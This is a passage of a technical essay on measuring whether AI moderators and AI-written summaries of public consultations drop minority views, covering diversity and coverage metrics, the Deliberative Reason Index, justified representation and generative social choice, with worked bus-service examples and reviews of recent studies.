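To find out whether an AI moderator has lost views, researchers need to measure how varied the views in a discussion are. They can do this in several ways, and even a simple omission looks bigger or smaller depending on the measure they choose.

Suppose ten people comment on a bus service. Six want later buses, three want lower fares and one wants step-free stops, and the three views have nothing in common. An AI summary gives later buses and lower fares their proper weight but leaves out step-free stops.

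| Measure | Ten comments | Summary | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people whose view appears | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.60 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Effective number of views | 2.45 | 1.89 | 23% |
| Number of views | 3 | 2 | 33% |

In the two middle rows, the summary's figures describe the nine people whose views remain. The effective number of views takes into account how evenly people are spread across them:

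effective number = e^(−Σ p × ln p)

Here p is the share of people who hold a view, and the sum runs over all the views. The exponent is the entropy, which is higher when it is harder to guess which view a random person holds. Three equally popular views would give an effective number of 3. In this example, the number starts at 2.45 because most people want later buses.

All of these figures are correct. Landemore's reason for valuing diversity supports counting the views, while Habermas's supports measuring the share of people. Researchers should choose a measure before they see the results. Otherwise they could report the same summary as losing either a tenth of the discussion or a third of it.

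### How far apart the comments are

Mean pairwise distance is the average distance between two texts:

mean pairwise distance = sum of (1 − cosine similarity) over all pairs / number of pairs

Ten comments make 45 pairs. If comments that share a view have a similarity of 1 and all others have a similarity of 0, 27 pairs are at distance 1 and the rest at 0, so the average distance between pairs is 27/45 = 0.60. *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026), a study of how to make models simulate more varied opinions, uses this average as its main measure because it doesn't depend on the number of texts.

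The average distance between pairs of views barely changes, however, when a rare view is lost. If 10 people out of 1,000 want step-free stops and the rest split two to one between later buses and lower fares, removing the request for step-free stops lowers the average only from 0.456 to 0.445. The average can even rise when a view disappears. If one resident wants later buses every night, another wants none, and a third wants them only on weekends, the third view probably lies between the other two. Removing it leaves the two extremes, which are further apart than the average pair was before.

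Measuring the distance between a summary's own sentences can also mislead. A summary with one sentence on later buses and one on fares contains a single pair, at distance 1, so its mean pairwise distance is 1.00. The mean for the ten comments is only 0.60, even though they include a view that the summary dropped. The comments score lower because people repeat each other, which a good summary avoids. A fair comparison would use a human summary of the same length.

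Counting clusters is a better way to notice rare views. In Yao's version, each text starts as its own cluster, and the software keeps merging the two most similar clusters until the average similarity between the closest two falls below 0.65. The number of clusters depends heavily on this threshold. In one example, two comments about late buses have a similarity of 0.96, and a comment about a ramp has similarities of 0.28 and 0 to them. These three comments form two clusters at a threshold of 0.65, three at 0.97, and one at 0.1.

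The number of clusters also grows with the number of texts. If we pick five of the ten bus comments at random, they will contain 2.4 views on average, and half the time they will miss the one about stops. A short discussion can therefore look narrower than a long one even if nobody has suppressed anything. Ecologists have the same problem when they count species, and they solve it with rarefaction. They draw equally large random samples from each collection, count the species, repeat this many times and average the results.

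Yao found that models with detailed personas produced about 40% fewer opinions per question than models with none. But in samples of equal size, the opinions from models with personas fell into 13% to 61% more categories.

The Vendi score estimates the effective number of views without sorting texts into clusters. It starts with a table of the similarities between every pair of the n texts, including each text's similarity of 1 to itself, and divides every entry by n. The table's eigenvalues, written λ below, show how much of the collection lies along each independent direction. They take the place of the shares in the entropy formula:

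Vendi score = e^(−Σ λ × ln λ)

In the bus example the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (the rest are 0), so the score is again 2.45. But people who share a view rarely phrase it identically. If two comments that share a view have a similarity of 0.8 instead of 1, the score rises to 4.37, although there are still only three views. If an AI moderator then rewrote the comments so that those sharing a view had identical wording, the score would return to 2.45. It would fall by 44% with no view lost, nearly twice as much as it falls when the stops are dropped.

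Majer and colleagues raise a different objection, that diversity scores like this one don't show which perspectives are missing. A council that learned its score had fallen from 2.45 to 1.89 would still not know that it had lost the comment about step-free stops.

### Which views appear

Coverage measures avoid that problem by checking for each view separately. The simplest is set coverage:

set coverage = opinion groups whose view appears / all opinion groups

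OvertonBench, a test of models' answers, uses a measure of this kind. Yang and colleagues describe it as grounded in human judgements and contrast it with PluralEval, which uses a model to identify which groups' opinions an answer expresses. Either approach could also work for a summary of a discussion.

Set coverage gives a group of one the same weight as a group of six, so it is good at detecting a lost minority view. But the score depends on how the analyst draws the groups. If the analyst splits the people who want later buses into a weekday group and a weekend group, a summary that mentions both covers three of four groups instead of two of three. Set coverage also counts a passing mention as much as a whole paragraph.

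The measure that Yang and colleagues built needs no groups:

coverage = human responses within a set distance of some model text / all human responses

This distance is the median, across the human responses, of how far each one is from its 15th-nearest neighbour. Choosing a shorter or longer distance changes the result considerably. On the task of finding unusual uses for an object, the models reached 21% of the human benchmark with a short distance, 40% with the median and 60% with a long one. They fell short at every setting, so the shortfall itself is much more certain than its size.

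Yang and colleagues also calculate the share of the model's texts that are close to something a person wrote. Suppose people suggest four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing, and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing, and using it as a lash. The model covers three of the four human ideas, missing only the belt, and two of its three ideas are close to a human one, the exception being the lash. For a summary, this check could flag claims that no participant made.

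Other researchers score each participant. Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, uses this formula:

a person's coverage = highest cosine similarity between their comment and any sentence in the summary

An average score of 0.5 means little by itself, so Mahajan compares it with a baseline. The software picks as many random comments as the summary has sentences, scores everyone again as if those comments were the summary, and repeats this 2,000 times. A careful summary should score better than random comments, but two official Canadian summaries did not.

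The baseline has an unfair advantage, though. Members of the public write more like each other than like officials, so random comments may score well partly because of their style. Mahajan found that rhetorical register, roughly how people wrote, predicted their coverage even after accounting for other factors. Rewriting the random comments in official prose before scoring them would be fairer.

Mahajan counts people as excluded if their score is more than one standard deviation below the average. In any bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people fall below that line, however good the summary is. If a better summary raised everyone's score by the same amount, the same people would still count as excluded. The total share excluded is therefore a poor measure of a summary's quality. Comparing the rates for people with different views is more informative, because a fair summary shouldn't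 put one side below the line much more often than the other.

### How much weight each view gets

A summary can cover every view and still skew the discussion. To detect this, Majer and colleagues compare each view's share of the human text with its share of the model's text, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

divergence = entropy of the averaged shares − average of the two entropies

The divergence is 0 if the shares match exactly and 0.69 if the two texts have no views in common. In the bus example, the people's shares are 60%, 30% and 10%. The summary that drops the stops and keeps the other views in proportion has a divergence of 0.036. A summary that gives each of the three views a third of its space has a divergence of 0.053. The summary that leaves out a view therefore scores better than the one that includes all three.

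The Wasserstein distance has the same weakness. It treats the two sets of shares as piles of earth and finds the cheapest way to turn one into the other. Mahajan uses the version that squares each distance:

W₂ = √(smallest possible sum of amount moved × distance²)

Unrelated views are √2 apart if each embedding has length 1. Dropping the stops moves 10% of the weight, so the distance is √(0.1 × 2) = 0.45. The distance is 0.73 for the summary that gives every view equal space.

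Unlike the divergence, the Wasserstein distance accounts for how similar the views are. Replacing "later buses" with "later trams" adds less to the distance than replacing it with "lower fares", which seems right. But both measures need to be reported with a coverage figure, because giving a small group more than its share is a very different fault from leaving it out. Neither measure shows whether every large enough group got something that represents it, as justified representation requires.

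### Variety within groups and between them

An AI facilitator could also make all the discussions alike while leaving each one as varied as before. Suppose one group talks equally about later buses and fares, and another talks equally about step-free stops and safety. Each group has an effective number of 2, and together they have 4. If a facilitator steers both groups toward buses and fares, each still scores 2, but together they also score only 2. Measuring each group separately would miss this loss of half the views.

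Yao separates these two kinds of variety with a formula adapted from ecology:

diversity between A and B = V(A and B together) − a × V(A) − b × V(B)

V is the Vendi score, and a and b are the shares of the texts that come from A and B. Without the facilitator, the result is 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, and with it, 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Researchers can use the same formula to compare all the AI-moderated discussions with all the human-moderated ones. If the two sets are equally varied but the result is high, people are voicing different views in the AI-moderated discussions, but no fewer of them.

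Yao identifies those views by looking for clusters in one set that have no close match in the other. Chance alone produces many such clusters. When Yao randomly split answers from a single condition in half, about 30% of the clusters still appeared unique to one half, and the diversity between the halves was about 4 instead of 0. A finding that 30% of views vanished under AI moderation could therefore be due to chance. Yao subtracts this background level from the results, and studies of real discussions should do the same.

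### The Deliberative Reason Index

None of these measures shows whether people understand why they disagree. The Deliberative Reason Index tries to measure this meta-consensus by checking whether people who share reasons also share preferences. Niemeyer and Veri explain the calculation:

1. Each participant rates a set of statements about the issue, usually 20 to 40, and ranks a handful of policy options.
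2. For each pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similarly the two rated the statements and how similarly they ranked the options. Both figures are rank correlations, which run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order).
3. The researchers take the gap between the two correlations and divide it by √2. On a graph of one correlation against the other, this is the pair's distance from the line where the two are equal.
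4. They average the distances and convert the result to a scale:

index = 1 − 2 × average distance / largest possible average distance

A score of 1 means that agreement on reasons always matches agreement on policy. A score of 0 means that the average distance is half the maximum, and −1 means that it is the maximum.

Flechtner gives a simpler formula, 1 − 2 × the average gap, but its scores can fall below the stated range of −1 to 1. Correlations run from −1 to 1, so a gap can be as large as 2. Two people who agree on every consideration but rank the options in opposite orders would score 1 − 4 = −3. Even a group of five, the size of Flechtner's simulated assemblies, can score −1.5 if its members rate the considerations identically and rank the options as differently as possible.

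Flechtner's formula is the original one with the largest average distance fixed at √2/2, or about 0.71, the value Niemeyer and Veri give for very large groups. For a group of three, they give 0.47. Both values are too low for a group of three, because three people can agree on every consideration and rank three options as 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, which gives an average distance of 1.06.

This makes little difference to the small gains Flechtner reports. But researchers shouldn't read −1 as the worst possible score, or compare very negative scores from groups of different sizes. They should also say which formula they used, because *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), a software package for calculating the index, offers an original and an "adjusted" version and uses the adjusted one by default.

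#### What the index can detect

A citizens' jury in Queensland, Australia, shows what the index adds. Twelve people considered the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a protected rainforest. At the start, they largely agreed that the forest and nearby reef needed protection but disagreed about whether to upgrade the road or close it. Niemeyer and Veri blame misleading campaign arguments for this mismatch. By the end, a strong majority wanted to close the road, and the index had risen from about 0 to 0.49. The jurors' views on the considerations had changed fairly little, so a survey of those views alone would have missed most of the change.

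The index measures how closely the size of people's disagreement about policy matches the size of their disagreement about what matters, not how much they agree. Suppose Maya and Tom disagree about cancelling a late bus to pay for step-free stops. Their ratings of the considerations have a correlation of −0.3, and their rankings of the options have a correlation of −0.4. They agree on very little, but they score 0.8 on Flechtner's formula because the gap between the two correlations is only 0.1.

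However, a group that thinks alike about everything would score a perfect 1. This makes the index dangerous as the only test of an AI moderator, because the moderator could raise it by talking everyone into the same reasons and the same policy. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, accept that such conformity would raise the score, but argue that it doesn't explain the gains they found in 16 of 19 forums. Participants answered the surveys in private, and in the forums they show as examples, pairs who still disagreed also became more consistent. This is a reasonable defence of those results, but each new study would have to repeat the check.

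Flechtner's solution is to report the average distance between participants' survey answers as well:

D = sum of the distances between all pairs of people / number of pairs

Here the distance between two people is the square root of the sum of their squared differences on every item. A rise in the index with little change in D suggests that people understand each other better without having become more alike. D also avoids the problem of wording, since everyone responds to the same statements. But D grows with the number of items, so it can only be compared between groups that took the same survey. It also can't measure differences in views that the survey leaves out.

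The index also depends on the survey. Vague statements that everyone can accept may raise the score, and leaving out a crucial consideration may lower it. *How Deliberation Happens* adds that a score of 0 can have different causes, including entrenched camps that use only the reasons that suit them. Kreia Umbelino and Veri's software includes a check against chance. It randomly shuffles the links between considerations and preferences, 10,000 times by default, and counts how often the shuffled data score at least as high as the real data.

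### Wording and opinion

Most text-based measures rely on embeddings, which can fail to separate opinion from wording. An embedding model learns to place texts close together when they use similar words in similar contexts, so texts by two people who disagree may be closer together than texts by two people who agree but write in very different styles.

One way to reduce the problem is to extract the opinions first. Yao had a language model turn each answer into self-contained statements that somebody could agree or disagree with, and leave out remarks such as "I agree with your point". People who checked 398 samples judged 98.2% of the extracted opinions correct. But that figure doesn't show how many opinions the model missed, and it may have missed unusual ones more often. The extraction also removed hedges, so it would hide the kind of edit that Abdulhai and colleagues found, in which a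 model deleted a student's "perhaps".

Using several embedding models guards against the quirks of any one of them. Yao used three, and they ranked the conditions similarly, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.96. But if all three place opposite statements close together, their rankings will share the same error. On a yes-or-no question, researchers can place texts on a line between two opposite sentences, as in the Habermas Machine study. This is much less useful when a question has many possible answers.

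Human readers provide a more independent check. Yao's embeddings showed more variety in several models' answers when the prompt gave only an occupation than when it added details such as age and race. Yao then asked people to compare 42 matched pairs of answers without knowing which prompt had produced each one. Readers found the occupation-only answer broader in 38% of judgements and the more detailed persona's answer broader in 29%, and saw no real difference in 32%. This agrees with the embeddings, but it could be due to chance. A difference that embeddings detect clearly may be too small for readers to notice.

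### Models as judges

Researchers could instead ask a language model whether a summary represents each view. The model would handle negation better than an average of embeddings does, but its judgements may still match people's only weakly. Flechtner cites research in which model judges agreed with each other about surface features but missed the substance. Such a judge might accept a fluent sentence about "transport needs" as representing a request for a ramp, even though the person who made the request would see that the sentence contains no commitment.

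A loss of viewpoints is hard to measure partly because people disagree about what counts as representation. One resident may accept "better access" as a fair description of step-free stops, while another sees it as an evasion. A judge that gives a single score can't match both opinions. It also reads only the text, whereas participants know what they meant.

High agreement rates can hide the problem. Suppose 2% of comments raise a minority view, and a model judge never detects it. The judge still agrees with human coders on 98% of comments. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

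kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Somebody who always answered "no" would agree with the coders 98% of the time, so kappa is (0.98 − 0.98) / 0.02 = 0. For minority views, it is even more useful to report how often the judge detected the view in comments that contain it, which here was 0% of the time.

Participants can also say whether a summary represents them. But researchers still need to check the text, because when Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some people's opinions, those people agreed with the group statement only slightly less than the others did.

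### What a sound test would look like

A good test of an AI facilitator would compare discussions with no moderator, a trained human moderator and an AI moderator. All the groups would get the same question, briefing and amount of time. Comparing the AI-moderated groups with the unmoderated ones would show the AI's total effect, and comparing them with the human-moderated ones would show whether that effect is any worse than the usual alternative. Without the unmoderated groups, researchers couldn't tell if both kinds of moderator had narrowed the discussion.

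Researchers should assign people to groups at random and then assign whole groups to conditions. The unit of analysis should be the group, because one talkative member can change what everyone else says. With 40 groups of five in each condition, a study has 40 diversity scores per condition, not 200. Comparing pairs of people requires even more caution because the pairs overlap. The Queensland jury had 66 pairs, but each juror belonged to 11 of them, so one unusual juror could affect a sixth of the pairs. To study individual answers, researchers can use a multilevel model, as Niemeyer and colleagues did, to account for similarities among people in the same forum.

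Everyone should complete a private survey before and after the discussion. The first survey records views that people may never voice, which a transcript would miss. A control group that takes both surveys without any discussion would show how much answers change anyway. In a Swedish study that Niemeyer and colleagues analysed, the index rose in both groups that deliberated but not in the control group.

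To compare the transcripts, researchers would remove the moderator's messages, extract the opinions and draw samples of equal size from each group. They should also report the results before equalising the sample sizes. In Huq and colleagues' experiments, people with AI suggestions wrote fewer messages of their own. If a discussion loses some views as a result, that loss is part of the AI's effect, and equal samples would hide it.

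Two human coders who don't know which condition each transcript came from should then mark the positions and reasons in it. Their list of views should draw on all three conditions, since a list from the AI-moderated groups alone would miss the views that the AI had suppressed. Embeddings can extend the analysis to more text than people can read. A loss that appears in both the coders' results and those of several embedding models is probably real, but one that appears only in the embeddings may just be a change in style.

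Even this design could easily miss the loss of a rare view. If 2% of people hold a view, only about 10% of five-person groups (roughly four out of 40) will include anyone who holds it. Researchers could run many more groups, but it would be cheaper to use the first survey to find people with minority views and place one in every group. They could then count how often that person voices the view under each condition. This would directly test whether an AI moderator leads people to keep quiet, but it would not show how often the view comes up in ordinary groups.

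A test of summaries can be simpler, because the comments already exist. Human analysts and the AI would summarise the same sets of comments with the same word limit. A random selection of comments of that length would serve as the baseline, in place of the condition with no moderator. Coders who don't know who wrote each summary would check which views it contains. The model should summarise each set several times, since its output varies from run to run. Repeated summaries of one consultation don't show how the model handles others, so the test also needs many different sets of comments, including some where the minority view is blunt, badly written or hostile to the people who asked the question.

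## How to test whether every sizeable group is represented

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, offers a pass-or-fail test of representation. The test treats a summary as an election in which the comments are candidates, and checks whether any group large enough to deserve a place in the summary went without one. With a diversity score, an official who learns that the score has fallen by a third still has to decide whether that is acceptable.

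The basic test is justified representation, which Haris Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for electing committees. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, apply it to online comments. Suppose n people each approve some comments, and an organiser picks k comments for a list. The list passes if it meets this condition for every possible group:

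if at least n/k people all approve the same comment, at least one of them approves something on the list

With 100 residents and five places, n/k is 20. Say 40 residents want later buses, 25 want lower fares, 20 want step-free stops and 15 want more shelters, and each approves only comments that make their own request. An organiser who picks the five most popular comments may get five versions of "run the buses later". That list fails because the groups of 25 and 20 are each entitled to a place but have none. Replacing two of the five comments with one on fares and one on step-free stops fixes this. The group of 15 is too small to be entitled to a place, so the list can pass without a comment on shelters.

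The 15 residents would have a claim if the list had seven places, since 100/7 is about 14.3. *Proportionality from Sampled Approvals* (2026) also defines a stricter version, called Droop, in which any group larger than n/(k+1) has a claim. Here that means at least 17 people, so the 15 would still have no claim. Five places are enough to satisfy everyone who does, because six separate groups of 17 would need 102 residents.

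The test groups people by what they approve, so nobody has to record participants' age, race or party, and the groups can differ from one topic to the next. By contrast, platforms such as Polis promote comments that win approval across a few opposing camps. Revel and colleagues warn that this may favour moderate comments and leave out people with more ideological views.

A weakness of justified representation is that a whole group counts as represented if just one member approves of a selected comment. If one of the 20 people who want step-free stops also approves of a selected comment about later buses, the other 19 are too few to have a claim of their own. Revel and colleagues accept that this looks like a minimal requirement. But when they ranked real comments about campus protests, enforcing the requirement meant that more people approved of at least one selected comment.

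### Space in proportion

Justified representation guards against leaving out a large group, but not against giving groups space out of proportion to their size. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, a list with one statement for each side passes the test, even though it gives both sides equal space.

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) propose a stronger version called balanced justified representation. It assigns each person to one statement, with the same number of people per statement (20 in the bus example). The list fails if 20 people would all rate the same missing statement at or above some level, such as 5 out of 6, but all rate their assigned statements below that level. The 40 residents who want later buses now need two statements, because only 20 of them can be assigned to one and the other 20 would make the list fail.

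Other strong versions add up a person's agreement with every statement on the list, which can favour vague statements. Suppose a list for two people has room for two statements. Each person has a specific statement that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both rate two vague statements 2. Adding up the ratings favours the vague pair, which gives each person 4 points instead of 3. Balanced justified representation requires the two specific statements, because it counts only how well one statement captures each person's view.

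### Writing a list that passes

The statements on the list don't have to be comments that participants wrote. In generative social choice, the method that Fish and colleagues developed, a language model writes new ones. Unlike the Habermas Machine, it doesn't look for a single statement that suits everybody, so the list can contain statements that contradict each other. With 100 people and five places, it works like this:

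1. The model writes a statement for the people who don't have one yet. It aims to make the 20th-highest rating among them as high as possible, which means finding something that 20 of them strongly agree with.
2. The model predicts how each remaining person would rate the statement.
3. The algorithm adds the statement to the list and assigns it to the 20 people with the highest predicted ratings, who then drop out.
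4. The process repeats with everyone else until the list has five statements.

Fish and colleagues prove that the finished list satisfies balanced justified representation if the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts every rating correctly. The guarantee holds against any statement that anyone could write, not just those that participants submitted.

To prove this, suppose the list failed, so that 20 people would all give some missing statement at least a 5 but all rate their assigned statements below 5. All 20 were still waiting at the start of the round in which the first of them dropped out, so the model could have written the missing statement then, and its 20th-highest rating would have been at least 5. The statement the model wrote must have had a 20th-highest rating at least as high. Everyone who dropped out in that round, including at least one of the 20, therefore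 rates their statement at 5 or more, which contradicts the assumption.

The model also has to be able to write for enough people at once. With 100 people and five places, no method can guarantee even ordinary justified representation if the model can write for only 16 people at a time. But the proof relies on contrived preferences. If opinions vary in a reasonably orderly way, for instance along a few political dimensions, the model can work from random samples and the guarantee will very probably hold. The sample size doesn't depend on the number of participants, so the method could in principle serve a whole country, although longer lists need much larger samples.

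#### The trial on abortion

Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o to predict a participant's rating from their other survey answers. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.93 points on a seven-point scale. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time. It was poor at identifying which people might agree with each other, so the researchers used clustering to find like-minded groups and had GPT-4o write a statement for each.

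In August 2024, 100 US residents wrote about their views on abortion, and the system produced five statements from what they wrote. Three were clearly pro-choice, one was pro-life, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 residents then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 raters to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100 raters, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

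The researchers also gave GPT-4o all 100 people's answers and asked for five statements in a single prompt. That list scored 78, compared with 84 for the algorithm's list, and three people felt less than well represented. Since the simpler method came close, most of the success may come from the model, or from a topic whose main positions are familiar, rather than from the algorithm.

Fish and colleagues also looked for groups whose members would all have been better served by a statement from the other list. The largest such group had five people when they tested the algorithm's list and nine when they tested the single-prompt list. A list would have failed if the group had reached 20. The result favours the algorithm, but each list was tested against only five alternatives. Because the raters hadn't written the original answers, the trial can't show whether the people who did would recognise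 their views in the list.

### When the model is wrong

No real model meets the theorem's assumptions. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) works out how much of the guarantee still holds when the model makes mistakes.

Suppose the model's predictions are never off by more than one point, and its statements always attract at least 80% as many supporters as the best possible statement would. The guarantee then protects groups of 25 instead of 20, because 20/0.8 = 25. It also loosens by two points, twice the prediction error. If 25 people would all give some missing statement a 6, at least one of them gives their assigned statement a 4 or higher. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the two-point loss.

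Small errors weaken the guarantee but don't eliminate it. However, the calculation requires a limit on the largest error, and GPT-4o's average of 0.93 doesn't provide one. A model that is accurate for most people but badly wrong about one group could still leave that group out.

Boehmer and colleagues also replace the fixed number of places with a word limit, which helps smaller groups. In a 100-word summary for 100 residents, each person in effect controls one word. The 15 residents who want shelters were too few to claim one of five places, but they can claim a statement of up to 15 words.

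They built a system called PROSE on this principle and tried it on patients' drug reviews and on comments from the Polis discussion in Bowling Green. They used a separate GPT-4o prompt to rate the results in place of the participants, and PROSE's lists scored higher on average than those from four simpler methods. They then tested each list against 100 other statements. For PROSE's list, 5% to 19% of these statements revealed a group with a valid complaint, compared with 13% to 65% for a list that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt.

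So PROSE came closer to the guarantee but didn't achieve it, even by a model's estimate of what people wanted. That estimate is also uncertain. The prompt PROSE used to predict ratings and the prompt that graded its lists were meant to capture the same preferences, but their answers correlated fairly weakly.

A vote would be a better check. Fish and colleagues suggest that, when the stakes are high, participants should rate the model's list alongside statements that other participants propose. Organisers would adopt the list only if none of those statements gave a large enough group grounds for complaint. This wouldn't rule out a better statement that nobody had thought of, but it would use participants' actual ratings instead of predicted ones.

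### Auditing the questions put to experts

Organisers can also use justified representation to check lists that people have already made. In a deliberative poll, small groups propose questions for a panel of experts, and a moderator picks the few that the panel has time to answer. De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, audited these choices in 12 sessions on the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform. Eight sessions came from a 2023 deliberation on US democratic reform, and four from forums on AI that Meta sponsored in 2023 and 2024. In each session, participants proposed 48 to 293 questions, and the moderator picked 7 to 11.

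Participants hadn't voted on every question, so the audit estimates how well a question serves somebody from its cosine similarity to the question that person proposed. A list serves each person as well as its closest question does. The algorithm then looks for the largest group with a complaint:

1. Take one of the proposed questions and a cut-off, such as a similarity of 0.6.
2. Count the people who are above the cut-off for that question but not for anything on the list.
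3. Repeat this for every proposed question and every cut-off that could change the count, and keep the largest count.
4. Divide it by n/k.

With 100 people and five places, the score is 24/20 = 1.2 if the largest group has 24 people, and 0.6 if it has 12. A list passes if it scores below 1, and lower is better. De and colleagues found a faster version that sorts people by similarity and checks all the cut-offs in one pass. They built the audit into the platform, so moderators can see a list's score before using the list.

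The researchers compared the moderators' lists with random ones, with lists that GPT-4o wrote after reading all the questions, and with lists that an optimisation program picked from the participants' own questions to get the lowest possible score. The table shows averages across the 12 sessions. In the random and typical GPT-4o rows, each session's score is the mean for 100 lists.

| How the list was made | Average score | Range | Sessions failed |
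|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.25 | 1.08 to 1.46 | 12 |
| Moderator's choice | 1.10 | 0.74 to 2.23 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, typical list | 0.82 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, best of 100 lists | 0.44 | 0.28 to 0.58 | 0 |
| Optimised choice | 0.37 | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0 |

Moderators' lists failed the test in half the sessions. In the worst case, there were 293 questions for 11 places, so any group of 27 was entitled to representation, but a group of about 60 had none. A typical GPT-4o list did better than the moderator's in ten sessions and worse in two. Generating 100 lists and keeping the best one improved representation far more than just using a model. Using optimisation to choose from the participants' own questions worked better than the best of the 100 lists in six sessions and equally well in three. This also keeps people's own words, which they may trust more, but it can be too slow for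 a large live event.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the moderators. They never saw this score, while the optimisation program and the best-of-100 method used it to choose their lists. Moderators also sometimes put several similar questions to the panel together, and the audit counted only one from each set at a time. This happened in the two sessions where the moderators scored worst, so the scores may understate how well those lists served people.

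A low score also doesn't guarantee a useful list. In the first session, the optimised list included a question about how to change the system "to benefit all Americans in their voting right", which is close to many people's concerns but hard for an expert to answer. The moderator's list included one about how much it would cost to update voting machines.

The optimised lists still passed when De and colleagues scored them with two other embedding models, so the result doesn't depend on one model. But nobody asked the participants whether the selected questions covered what they wanted to know, and embeddings may be nearly identical for a hostile question and a friendly one on the same subject. The audit also can't count people whose questions never reached the list of proposals, so a list can score perfectly even if a facilitator has discouraged somebody from raising a point.

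### Groups too small to have a claim

In Weinberg's imagined transit plan, 200 of 10,000 comments concern one neighbourhood. Under the test, those residents would be entitled to a place on a list only if it had at least 50 places. They would do slightly better in a 500-word summary, where their 2% share would be ten words. The test suits Habermas's reason for valuing diversity better than Landemore's, because it protects views according to how many people hold them and so gives no protection to one person's objection, however brilliant.

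Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, measured this trade-off using opinions about protests from samples of up to 307 Americans, and found that no rule did best on every criterion. On divisive questions, rules based on justified representation did well at leaving few people without any opinion they approved of, especially when the list had only two or three places. Picking the most popular opinions did no better than picking at random. A rule that selected for variety usually covered unusual opinions best, but it doesn't guarantee that large groups are represented.

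An organiser could represent every sizeable group and also include views that are rare but important. In the bus example, three comments are enough to satisfy ordinary justified representation, which leaves two places for such views. Balanced justified representation leaves less room for them because it requires a second place for later buses.

### When there is room for only one statement

When there is only one place, k is 1 and n/k equals n, so only a group containing every participant has a claim to representation. Justified representation therefore does not protect minorities when an AI mediator writes one statement for everybody.

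Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, propose a different guarantee for this case, the proportional veto core. It lets a group block a statement in proportion to the group's size:

a group can block a statement if everyone in it prefers more than a share 1 − (group's share of the people) of the possible statements

In the earlier example, five residents choose between later buses (A), a compromise (B) and lower fares (C). Three rank A over B over C, and two rank C over B over A. The Schulze method picks A. But the two who rank A last are 40% of the group, so they can block A if they prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. They prefer two out of three, so they can. The other three can block C for the same reason. Nobody can block B, so the compromise is the only statement left.

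Chooi and colleagues give a starker example of what the Schulze method allows. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements that voters see as interchangeable and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins, because the number of neutral statements doesn't affect the result. With 100 voters, any two who rank the insult last could block it under the veto rule, because they prefer 99% of the statements to it and a group of two only needs to prefer more than 98%.

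The veto depends on which statements the model tends to write. If most of its drafts lean toward one side, the other side will find it harder to name enough statements that it prefers. Chooi and colleagues tested the idea only on preferences simulated by ChatGPT. In those tests, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that a sizeable group could have blocked. Statements written directly by a model did well only when the model had suitable information about the population.

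Even a perfect veto protects people only from the statements they like least. The two residents who want lower fares avoid A but get B, which neither ranked first. If the list had three places, they would have had a claim to a statement of their own.

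## Whether AI summaries leave out minority views

In 2022, Bakker and colleagues warned that somebody could present a machine-written consensus as unanimous and so misrepresent the people who disagreed. In 2023, Christopher Small and colleagues, several of whom develop Polis, warned that a language model summarising a Polis discussion might overstate majority views and neglect minority ones. Researchers have since tried to measure this loss. One study had 18 models summarise opinions that people wrote for it, and another audited a report that the Canadian government drafted with the help of AI.

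Both studies found that the people whose views the summaries reflected least well tended to hold unusual or critical views. Neither compared the summaries with ones that human analysts had written from the same comments, so the studies are better evidence that summaries underrepresent minority views than that using AI causes this.

### Ten questions and 18 models

In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset, DeliberationBank. They asked people in the United States ten questions, and 300 people answered each one in their own words, for a total of 3,000 opinions. Half the questions had two sides, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and the rest were open, such as how to improve tipping.

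Five models then wrote 750 summaries of samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion, read a summary and rated from 1 to 5 how well it reflected their perspective. They also rated how informative and neutral it was and whether they would want policymakers to use it, then compared it with a second summary.

Having people rate every summary from every model would cost too much, so the researchers trained a small language model on these judgements. Given the question, one person's opinion and a summary, it predicts that person's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers had 18 models summarise the 3,000 opinions, then used the small model to score each summary against every opinion it was based on.

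The models' overall averages differed little, ranging from 0.55 for the smallest model to 0.62 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues see this plateau as a failure to use larger inputs. It could also be good news, because summaries of 300 opinions reflected the average contributor about as well as summaries of 100.

Averages can hide what happens to minorities, so the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. One asked whether the Trump administration's tariffs would help or harm the country, and the other asked how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minority views in two ways:

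- They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, and counted those who said yes.
- They used embeddings to find the 10% of opinions that were least like their neighbours. On tariffs, they compared each opinion only with others that took the same side, so this method picks out unusual reasons. On AI, they compared it with others on the same theme.

The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored on representativeness, the rating for how well a summary reflects a person's perspective. The last column converts the gap into steps on the original five-point scale. One step equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, which the researchers rescaled to fit the comparisons between summaries.

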